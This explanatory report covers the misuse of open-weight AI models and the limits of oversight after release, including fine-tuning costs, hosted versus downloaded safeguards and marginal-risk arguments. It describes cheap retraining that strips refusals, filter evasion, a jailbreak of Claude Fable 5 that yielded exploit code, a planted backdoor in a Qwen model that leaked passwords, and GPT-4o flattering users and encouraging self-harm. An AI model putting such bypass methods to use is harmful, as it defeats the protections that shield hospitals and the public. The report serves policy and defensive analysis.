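# Misuse of downloadable AI models by non-state actors, and the limits of oversight after release

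## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and the actors of concern

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, for anyone to download. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have all released such models. Anyone who has the files can run the model on private hardware, copy it and train it further, out of the developer's sight. Most people do so for ordinary reasons, but criminals, terrorists and lone attackers can do the same. Researchers and governments disagree about how much a downloaded model could help them cause serious harm, and about what anyone could do to prevent that harm after release.

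In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research" but also warns that they can spread harmful capabilities quickly and irreversibly. In *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, calls the idea that these systems are inherently dangerous "misguided". It regards government restriction as the greater risk for now.

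### What a download contains

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Most of that computation is multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. Training sets their values. A person who opens the file that stores the weights finds only long tables of numbers, with no entry for a particular fact or rule.

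The size of the file depends on the number of weights. At two bytes each, a common precision, 8 billion weights fill about 16 gigabytes. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), by Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models, lists fifteen releases from June and July 2026, ranging from 556 million to 952 billion weights. At the same precision, the smallest takes up about 1.1 gigabytes, which a laptop handles easily, and the largest about 1.9 terabytes, which requires a group of specialised servers. Users can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, though this reduces quality somewhat. They can also rent hardware or pay an inference provider, a company that runs models (often made by others) and sells access to them.

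Besides the weights, a download usually includes a short description of the model's layout and the table used to split text into tokens. Free software can run the model from these files. The download usually lacks filters and monitoring. In the joint paper on which Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) is based, Microsoft and NVIDIA point out that open-weight models often arrive as bare files, whereas closed models frequently come with the provider's guardrails and security monitoring.

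People often call open-weight models "open-source", which usually overstates what the developer has released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, reserves that term for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can examine how they were made and rebuild them from scratch. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the data and much of the code. These missing parts matter less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run or modify a model.

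With a hosted model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. The user sends text over the internet and gets text back, and the developer can filter or log the text in both directions or close the user's account. The developer loses these controls when someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer.

### How fine-tuning works and why it is cheap

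Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts. For each token in the training text, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next, and compute −log *p*. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. The loss is the average over all N tokens:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it; θ)

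Here θ stands for all the weights. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter L, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats. Original training starts from random weights. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure, but starts from the released weights and trains on texts that the new user has chosen. The result is a modified copy, meaning a model whose weights someone other than the developer has changed.

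Suppose a law firm wants a model that drafts leases in its house style. It gathers 10,000 old documents of about 2,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. Developers train today's leading models on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. For a given model, the computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so if the original training used 20 trillion, one pass over the firm's documents takes about a millionth as much. The firm still has to pay for preparing the documents and for failed attempts. But it doesn't have to teach the model English or what a contract is, because the released weights already contain the results of the expensive original training.

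Memory is the harder constraint. Ordinary fine-tuning has to store several further numbers for each weight while it runs, often at higher precision, and as a result, Thinking Machines Lab estimates, it usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the same model does. Hu and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way round most of this. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the released weights as they are and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the tables (matrices) of weights inside the model, the adapted version is

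W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling constant, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Multiplied together, B and A give a matrix of the same size as W, so the two can be added. Take a W of 4,096 by 4,096, which has 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, each with 65,536 numbers. The firm trains 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 0.8%.

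Hu and colleagues reported that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) cut the number of weights to train 10,000-fold and memory use threefold on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. It saves less computation, because the frozen weights are still used in every calculation. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's results, says the method needs about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. In the lab's experiments on Llama and Qwen models, quality held up well on the small and medium datasets typical of this kind of work, but fell behind full fine-tuning when the dataset was too large for the added weights to absorb. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes adapting a 13-billion-weight Llama model to write clinical notes by training less than 1% of its weights.

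### Willingness and ability

Fine-tuning can change a model's willingness to comply with a request and its ability to produce a good result. The law firm might have problems with both. If the model can analyse a client's case well but keeps declining to comment on the client's chances in court, the problem is willingness, and examples of the wanted behaviour may solve it. If the model was never trained on the land law of the country in question, making it more willing will not produce a correct lease, so the firm has to supply texts that contain the law.

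Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but mostly leaves its abilities unchanged. Further training can undo it quickly and cheaply, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened it by accident. Undoing it gives a misuser access only to what the model could already do. Making a model more capable in a dangerous field is usually harder, because it requires finding good training material and recognising it as good, and a novice will struggle to do either. Developers can also limit a model's dangerous abilities before release by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

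The two are harder to tell apart when a computer can mark the answers. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so a model can improve at mathematics or programming without new teaching material. The change to the model can be small. Thinking Machines Lab trained a Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, and estimated that this supplied only about 320,000 bits of information. The smallest possible low-rank correction to that model has 3 million numbers, which is more than enough to hold that information. Fewer tasks in biology and chemistry can be scored this way, because testing a laboratory method usually requires an experiment.

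### Who might misuse a downloaded model

A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a government's direction. Lone individuals have the least money and nobody to check their work. Their aims range from revenge or ideology to notoriety and sexual exploitation, and their skill varies even more. Many have no technical training, but the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, acted alone in sending the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A capable model might give somebody working alone the help a colleague would otherwise provide, such as explaining a difficult step or spotting a mistake.

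Criminal groups want income. They have money, buy tools and stolen data from one another, and some are accomplished programmers. They will adopt a model if it makes fraud or extortion cheaper. Mass killing would bring them attention but no profit, so they are much less likely to try to build a biological weapon than to try to break into a company's network.

Terrorist organisations seek deaths, fear or political change, and some have had considerable resources. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists, its own premises and plenty of money, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Money and scientists did not guarantee success, but a group of that kind might have gained a good deal from competent advice.

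States have laboratories, lawful access to dangerous materials and years to work undisturbed. The richest can train their own powerful models, so they gain less from a public download. States can also threaten to retaliate against each other's territory and officials, but such threats don't deter an attacker who expects to die. The boundary between state and non-state actors is blurred because some governments hire or tolerate criminal hackers.

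The published warnings concern people with some competence more than complete beginners. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment with contributions from experts across 30 countries, warned that future open-weight releases would probably aid "even moderately skilled actors" in cyberattacks or biological experiments, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

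### Where the harm could be grave

Biological weapons cause the most concern because a contagious agent could spread far from the site of the attack and out of the attacker's control. Chemical weapons don't reproduce, so their effects stay closer to the point of release, though a small quantity in a crowded enclosed space can kill many people. In both fields a model can supply advice, but a person still has to obtain materials and do the physical work.

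Cyberattacks, whether meant to steal, extort money or shut down a hospital, happen entirely on computers, so a model can carry out some of the steps itself. Planning mass violence, such as a shooting or a bombing, requires less specialised knowledge, and much of the relevant information is already public. It is therefore hard to tell whether a model gave an attacker anything that a web search would not have.

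Offenders can use image-generating models, whose weights people can download and retrain in much the same way, to produce new child sexual abuse images or alter photographs of real children. Producing these images is itself harmful, so no later step has to succeed for harm to occur.

### How people use open-weight models in 2026

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. The number of downloads differs from the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of employees may count as a single download. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, far smaller than the most capable releases.

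Modified copies are common too. Hugging Face's site hosted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Only a minority of businesses fine-tune models, however. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which holds a stake in Anthropic, found that the share of AI developers who train models further rose from 6% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, and that 91% of those relied on outside partners, according to the Chinese news article *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026).

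Price explains much of the demand for open-weight models. In September 2026 they accounted for 72% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, but only 27% of the spending, according to figures from the consultancy Capgemini that Marchandon reported in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*. Capgemini put their price per token 87% below that of closed models. OpenRouter's customers are hardly typical of all users, and closed models remain more common in large companies. A report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that 73% had adopted closed models and 57% open ones, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

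Open models also help with privacy, because a hospital or law firm that runs one on its own machines need not send patient records or client papers to an outside company. Public bodies can adapt a model to local data under their own country's law, a use that Hugging Face (2026) describes along with work on protein folding and drug discovery. Researchers can examine the weights directly and test how a model fails, which hosted services rarely allow. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* cites Philip Rathle of the software firm Neo4j as saying that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face turned to open models for its defence because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. An organisation that runs a model itself must also secure and update it, which a hosted provider would otherwise do.

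## What a provider can do with a hosted model and not with a downloaded one

Suppose a man wants to extort money from a hospital and asks a language model to help him break into its records system. If the model is hosted, his request passes through computers that the developer controls, and the developer has several chances to stop him, some of them weeks later. If he uses a downloaded copy, many of those chances disappear, and how many depends on who owns the computer it runs on.

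### One request on a hosted service

To misuse a hosted model, a person first needs an account. Signing up usually gives the provider an email address, an IP address and often a payment card. Some providers also ask for proof of identity before giving access to sensitive features, a practice that banks call "know your customer". A criminal can give a false name or use a stolen card, so the provider may not learn who is making the requests, but the account still links those requests to one another.

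When he sends the request, an input filter checks it before the model answers. The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into harmless and possibly harmful. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by the American company Anthropic about one of its Claude models, says that staff deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. A trick that gets slightly past the filter then tends to get answers only to these requests, not to the dangerous ones. The drawback is that the service also refuses reasonable requests from honest programmers.

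If the request gets through, the model may refuse it because of its safety training. If the model complies, an output filter can check the answer and block it before he sees it. These layers are much stronger together than alone, provided they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the input filter misses one harmful request in ten, the model complies with one in five of those, and the output filter misses one harmful answer in ten. He would succeed once in 500 attempts. He can also make repeated attempts, and his real odds on each would be better than this because wording that hides his purpose from the input filter may also hide it from the model.

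A developer that hosts its model can store requests and answers, so repeated attempts to get round the safeguards leave a record. Anthropic kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study such attempts, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Staff or software can then look for patterns across many conversations. For example, forty questions about the same hospital's network look suspicious, even if a single question about the layout of hospital networks looks innocent.

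After an investigation, the developer can ban the user and refer the case to the police with whatever it knows about the account. The user may come back under another name, but the developer can also use the stored conversations to improve the filter, and the correction applies to every user at once, including him. As a last resort, the developer can withdraw the model.

Outsiders can seldom check how diligently developers enforce their usage rules. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reports that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they did so. Providers of hosted models have caught some misuse but missed other cases.

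### The same request on a downloaded copy

Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft offer open-weight models to their customers, as do specialist hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The man can also rent a computer from a cloud company and install the model himself, or run it on a machine he owns. In the table below, the column for the developer's service describes a hosted model, and the columns to its right describe an open-weight one.

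| Step | Developer's service | Third-party inference provider | Rented cloud computer | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Developer holds sign-up and payment details | Provider holds them; the developer usually doesn't see them | Cloud company holds them, but may not know that the customer runs a model | None |
| Input filter | Developer runs it | Provider may run one | Only if the user installs one | Only if the user installs one |
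| Model's own refusal | Present; the user cannot change the weights | Present if the provider runs an unmodified copy | Present until the user retrains the model | Present until the user retrains the model |
| Output filter | Developer runs it | Provider may run one | Only if the user installs one | Only if the user installs one |
| Log | Developer can keep requests and answers | Provider can keep them | Cloud company has billing and usage records, normally without the text | Only what the user keeps |
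| Later investigation | Developer can search across all its accounts | Provider can search its own accounts | Cloud company can follow up a complaint or court order | None, unless police find the machine |
| Ban | Ends access under that account | Ends access through that provider | Ends the rental; the user can take the files elsewhere | Impossible |
| Referral to authorities | Account details and text | Account details, and text if the provider keeps it | Account details | Nobody has anything to refer |
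| Correction of the safeguard | One update reaches every user | Provider can install it for its customers | Only if the user wants it | Only if the user wants it |
| Withdrawal of the model | Developer can end all access | Provider can drop the model; others may keep it | Cloud company can close the account; other copies survive | Impossible |

An inference provider could do almost everything the developer does, since it holds the account and the text passes through its machines. But it may have less reason to, because it didn't train the model, it competes with other hosts largely on price, and filtering costs money. Providers write their own terms. The American data company Databricks, for example, offers the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's Kimi models but forbids customers to use them to build competing AI systems. The man can go from one provider to the next until he finds a careless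 one, and the developer will learn of this only if a provider reports it.

He runs the model himself on a rented computer. The cloud company knows who pays, which processors he uses and for how long, but it doesn't normally read what its customers compute. To the company, six hours of his work look much like six hours of a law firm drafting leases. If the hospital or the police give it a reason, though, it can close his account and hand over its records.

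If someone runs a downloaded model on his own hardware to help him extort a ransom from a hospital, no provider can monitor or block him. The model may still refuse his requests until he retrains it not to, which costs little. Police may still catch him through the hospital's network records, the ransom payment or the contents of his computer, but they would have had that evidence even if he had never used AI.

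The best models are so large that he would struggle to run them privately. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the technology blog Interconnected. To use it he would probably have to rent hardware or go through an inference provider, and somebody else would then hold at least his payment details. He could run a smaller, weaker model at home. In a paper quoted by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA write that once users hold the weights, safeguards run by the provider are "no longer universally enforceable". Some hosts do still enforce them.

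### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all users within days of launch. On June 9 it had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only selected partners in defensive cybersecurity could use. On June 12 the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

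The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Mythos 5 went back first to a set of American organisations.

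Anthropic objected to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users over a technique it called narrow. It had an obvious commercial interest in objecting, but it also reported that every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration, a claim others could check.

Kimi K2.7 was among those models. Moonshot AI has published the weights of its Kimi models since the second generation. During the 19 days when nobody could use Fable 5, anyone with a copy of K2.7 could therefore do what had prompted the order, according to Anthropic's evidence. A government could have told Moonshot AI to stop offering the weights, but existing copies would have kept working.

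Had Anthropic published Fable 5's weights on June 9, an order three days later would have come too late for anyone who had already downloaded them. The new classifier would have protected only those who chose to install it. But honest customers would not have lost overnight a tool they depended on. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists among the benefits of open-weight models that providers can't change or discontinue them once people are using them.

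### Why the developer cannot regain control

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.

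At three million downloads a month, a developer who discovered a serious flaw ten days after release would face roughly a million downloads. Automated downloads inflate that figure, but everyone who had the model could easily make perfect copies for others. Stopping the downloads would still slow the spread, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, because casual users will not look for a copy elsewhere, but a person with a serious purpose needs to find only one.

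People also fine-tune the copies, merge them with other models, compress them and publish the results under new names, often in other countries. These versions can have the same flaw, and their makers may never hear of the correction. Casper and colleagues add that it becomes harder to say who is responsible for a harm when several people in different countries have each changed the model.

Publishing a corrected version of a downloadable model does not remove the copies people already have. Makers of ordinary software have the same problem, but a flaw in a program usually endangers the person running it, who therefore wants the fix. If the flaw is that a model will help someone break into a hospital's computers, it endangers the hospital, and the attacker has every reason to keep the old version. If someone publishes a new way to bypass the model's refusals two years after release, it will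 work on the old copies, and their owners can decline the fix.

The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. This should work with most users, who want the best model they can get. But someone misusing the old model would switch only if the replacement were better at what they wanted to do, and if they could then remove its safeguards, they would have a more capable model than before.

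In a staged release, a developer learns as much as possible about a model before giving up control of it. The developer first offers the model through its own service, watches how people use it, and then decides whether to publish the weights. Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 from July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27, so it had eleven days in which it could have decided not to publish. A short trial is more likely to reveal common problems than rare ones, and an attacker can wait until the weights are published before misusing the model.

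### Usage policies and licences

Nearly all the large developers also have an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses of their models. They make it binding through their terms of service or the licence for the weights. Klyman examined the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which published the weights of their main models. Most policies forbade fraud, harassment, disinformation and malware. Only the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability explicitly banned weapons-related content, although many of the others had a general rule against breaking the law.

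On a hosted service, the developer can enforce its policy by limiting the user's requests or closing the account. For a downloaded model, it has only a legal agreement, the licence. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), for example, anyone who uses the model agrees to follow Meta's usage policy. If they break it, Meta may end the agreement, and they must then delete the model and stop using it. California courts hear any dispute.

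To enforce these terms against the man with the hospital plan, Meta would have to find out that he had broken them, identify him, prove the breach, bring him before a Californian court and make sure that he had deleted every copy. It would fail at the first step, because a model running on private hardware sends nothing back to Meta that would reveal his name or what he asked. He is also unlikely to worry about breaking a contract, since he already risks prison for extortion.

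Klyman observes that proper enforcement might require developers to monitor users closely, which could invade people's privacy. Such monitoring would also remove one of the main reasons hospitals and law firms run models themselves. He also notes that nobody had yet tested in law whether developers could enforce the lists of forbidden uses in "Responsible AI" model licences, and that few people were paid to enforce them.

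The best-known breach of a downloadable model's terms became public only because the people responsible wrote about it. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, describes an academic paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 to answer military questions and called the result ChatBIT. Meta's terms forbade military use and espionage. The company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized", but the reporters noted that it had limited ways of enforcing its terms on a public model. They also found a paper by two researchers at a state aircraft maker that described using Llama 2 for work on electronic warfare.

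It is unclear how much ChatBIT achieved. Its developers used only 100,000 military dialogues, Reuters could not confirm what the model could do, and a Meta research executive doubted that so little data had added much. The case also concerns a state, whose military researchers publish papers for the same reasons as other academics, which criminals and terrorists do not usually do. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, concluded more generally that enforcing Meta's ban on military uses "remains a challenge".

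Usage policies have some effect without enforcement. Most users are not malicious, and Klyman argues that many will follow a clear rule even if nobody checks. A company's lawyers will read the licence before its engineers build a product on the model. But most of the people a policy deters would have caused little harm anyway.

The licence for Kimi K3, published in full on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, is unusual in dealing mainly with hosts. It requires users to obey the law, but it has no list of forbidden purposes and no clause about ending the licence or deleting the model. If a company sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must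 display the model's name. Purely internal use is exempt from these duties.

According to Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds the 20-million-dollar threshold. Earlier, a host could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without contacting the developer. Now the two must have a contract, which governments can restrict more easily than the use of a public file. Moonshot AI could also write filtering or reporting duties into these contracts, although the published licence doesn't require them. The hosting clause doesn't apply to someone who runs the model at home and sells nothing, and the duty to obey the law only repeats an obligation that person already has.

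Some developers attach no such conditions. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model, in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that doesn't restrict use. By choosing it, Meta gives up some influence over law-abiding companies but very little over criminals, because it had hardly any over them anyway.

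### Safeguards published with the weights

A developer can publish a filter with the weights, so that anyone who installs both gets some of the protection of a hosted service. But the filter is a separate program, and whoever runs the model can choose not to run it. The UK AI Security Institute says that users can trivially disable such safeguards, but still recommends them. They help prevent accidents, such as a homework assistant giving a child dangerous advice, and deliberate misuse by people with little technical skill. They also save small companies the work of building their own filters.

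Built-in reporting fails with downloaded models. The weights are only numbers and can't send messages. The program that runs them would have to send the reports, and users can choose among several free programs or disconnect the computer from the internet. A developer that required reporting would mostly receive reports from honest users.

A cryptographic signature lets a user confirm that a file is identical to the one the developer published. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking it before any other test, because a tampered model can behave normally until something triggers it. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid such a trigger in one of Alibaba's Qwen models as an experiment. When the trigger appeared during programming work, the model handed over the project's passwords and keys. Checking signatures helps protect users from other people's tampering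 but doesn't stop them from altering their own copies.

Investigators can use watermarks to trace models and their output. A developer can put a faint pattern into the weights, so that an investigator may recognise a modified copy under a new name, or make the model's output carry a mark that people don't notice. People can remove either with some effort. The UK AI Security Institute compares tracing models to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though some criminals avoid leaving prints. However, a watermark identifies only the model, not the person who used it. If police seize a thousand abusive images with the same mark, they learn which model offenders prefer, and the sites that host it can take it down, but police still have to find the offenders by other means. The institute thinks the main obstacle to wider use is probably the practical work of building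 these checks into the sites that distribute models.

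## The argument that open release adds to the danger, and the arguments against it

A developer's loss of control over a downloaded model does little damage if nobody wants to misuse the model, or if it gives a misuser nothing useful. The argument that open release adds to the danger therefore rests on claims about attackers as well as about software. It has four premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
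2. A shortage of skill and labour holds most of them back.
3. Capable models supply some of both.
4. Open release supplies the models without oversight, and for good.

If all four hold, open release makes mass harm more likely, though possibly only slightly. Much of the dispute is about the size of the effect.

### The argument in numbers

Expected harm is the harm to expect in an average year, given how often attacks succeed and how bad they are when they do. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break it down for catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity. The rate of attempts in turn depends on how many people have the intent and how many of those act on it, which gives

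H = N × a × s × D

Here N is the number of people who want to cause mass harm, a is the share of them who make an attempt in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average harm from a successful attempt. The marginal risk of a release is H with the release minus H without it.

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that 1,000 people have the intent and 2% of them make an attempt each year, for a total of 20 attempts. Without a model, 0.5% of attempts succeed, or 0.1 a year, which is one every ten years on average. With a capable model, 1.5% succeed, or 0.3 a year, which is one every three years and four months on average. The release therefore adds 0.2 successes a year.

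But perhaps the attackers could already download a slightly weaker model that gave them a 1.4% chance of success. They would then average 0.28 successes a year without the new release, which would add only 0.02.

| Best help available (invented figures) | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Successes a year | Chance of at least one success in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5% | 0.10 | 39% |
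| Older downloadable model | 1.4% | 0.28 | 75% |
| Newly released model | 1.5% | 0.30 | 78% |

The last column uses 1 − e^(−rT), the standard formula for the chance of at least one event when events happen independently at a steady rate. Here r is the expected number of successes a year and T is five years.

The added danger also depends on how long attackers can use the model. Suppose they had no comparable help before, and access adds 0.2 successes a year. Published weights stay available, so over five years they add 5 × 0.2, or one extra success. A hosted model that its developer withdraws after six months adds 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, even if its safeguards stop nobody. If the safeguards stop four attackers in five, it adds 0.02.

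The five-year figure assumes that nobody else would have published an equal model during that time. If another developer would have published one after a year, the first release accounts for only 0.2 extra successes. The estimate therefore depends heavily on release lag, the time it takes open-weight models to match hosted ones. Withdrawing a hosted model also achieves less if a rival offers one that is just as capable and no better guarded.

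The factors in the formula affect one another. A model might persuade more people that they could succeed, so that 30 try each year instead of 20. If the ten newcomers are so inept that they succeed only 0.5% of the time even with help, the total rises to 0.35 successes a year while the average chance of success falls to about 1.2%. Police could correctly report that the average attacker was becoming less competent, even though more attacks were succeeding.

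Kempkey and her co-authors do not estimate these quantities, but they judge which way AI-assisted planning would move them. They think it would probably raise both the attempt rate and the success rate, because a lone attacker gets some of the guidance that would otherwise require accomplices, without the risk that an accomplice talks. They call greater severity only a "realistic possibility", since the physical obstacles remain. They warn that a likely increase could still be tiny, and all their judgements assume that attackers obtain sufficiently capable models.

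Severity is the hardest factor to estimate. Suppose that 99 out of 100 successful attacks kill 50 people each and the other one kills 100,000. The average is then about 1,050 deaths per attack, and 95% of it comes from the worst attack. An analyst who accepts the same death tolls but thinks the worst case is ten times less likely would get an average of about 150. No non-state actor has ever carried out an attack that large, so there is no past frequency to show which estimate is right.

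Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that a deeper difficulty is that people can assign probabilities only to events they have thought of, and AI may be able to cause harms that nobody has thought of. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The American government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism, using imagined attacks such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Estimates made with the paper's method would still be guesses, but they would be more disciplined and easier to compare.

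### Intent, skill and hands-on work

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian observe that most terrorist organisations have shown limited interest in biological attacks with mass casualties. Even the Islamic State has supporters it would not want to infect. They worry more about cults and individuals who want society to collapse and have no supporters to lose. The FBI now classes some of these people as "nihilistic violent extremists". This suggests that the number of people who would use biological weapons is small but above zero, and that these people are unusually hard to deter.

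The sect Aum Shinrikyo belonged to this group, and its record is the best-known test of what money and education can achieve. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Scientists later examined a sample and identified a strain that vets use as a vaccine, which is practically harmless to people. Its sarin attack killed more than a dozen people and injured many others, but the nerve agent was impure and the attackers released it crudely, which probably limited the deaths.

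The anthrax letters of 2001 required far less money and no organisation. They killed five people and infected 17 more. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had spent much of his career working with anthrax in a well-equipped laboratory. But Ivins died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

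The cases suggest that practical experience with the particular organism matters more than wealth or a degree in a related subject. Ivins would have learned little from a model. Aum Shinrikyo might have benefited, because competent advice could have led the group to reconsider its choice of strain, but a model could not have given its members practice. The people who would gain most from a model are probably those with some training and equipment but no colleague who knows the particular problem, though nobody knows how many of them want to kill.

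Research on terrorism distinguishes explicit knowledge, which can go into a manual, from tacit knowledge, which comes from doing the work and learning from mistakes. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke's study of how the Islamic State adopts technology, gives an example of what happens when tacit knowledge is lost. The group's engineers in Iraq and Syria made increasingly lethal car bombs through trial and error. The quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of those engineers had died.

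A text model mostly provides explicit knowledge. Unlike a manual, it can also discuss a mistake that a user describes, so it may help the user learn faster. But it can respond only to what the user notices and reports, and a beginner may not notice what matters. Trials that compare people working with and without a model directly measure how much the model helps.

A model can carry out parts of a cyberattack itself, so one criminal may be able to do what used to take several, but laboratory work still needs as many people as before. The premise that models supply skill and labour is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology, where the possible harm is greater.

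Knowledge and planning may determine whether an ordinary bombing or shooting fails or kills many people. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute, argues this in *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense. He compares the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, with the much less deadly Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, whose perpetrators followed instructions in a magazine. The Oklahoma City bombers had military training and had studied manuals, and Brobst attributes the higher death toll largely to their better information. But they also had more experience, a vehicle full of explosives and a different kind of target, so the comparison doesn't show how much the information contributed.

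### Marginal risk and its critics

Whether open release adds to the danger depends on what it is compared with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open models compared with existing technologies, closed models or another suitable reference point. Most of the paper's 25 authors came from universities and non-profit organisations, but some worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open-weight models.

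They propose six steps for assessing any particular misuse. For the man who wants to extort money from a hospital, an analyst would first specify who he is, what resources he has and how he would use the model. The second step is to ask how often criminals already extort money from hospitals without open-weight models, and the third is to ask how well backups, security staff and the police already deal with them. Fourth, the analyst would examine the evidence that an open-weight model adds to this existing risk. Fifth, the analyst would consider how easily the hospital could improve its defences, perhaps by using the same model to find its own weak points. Finally, the analyst would state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

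Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though that did not make the studies wrong. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without checking whether the same information was on the internet.

They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because they saw few workable defences and because open image models, which run on a phone or laptop, let people without technical skill produce pictures of a chosen person.

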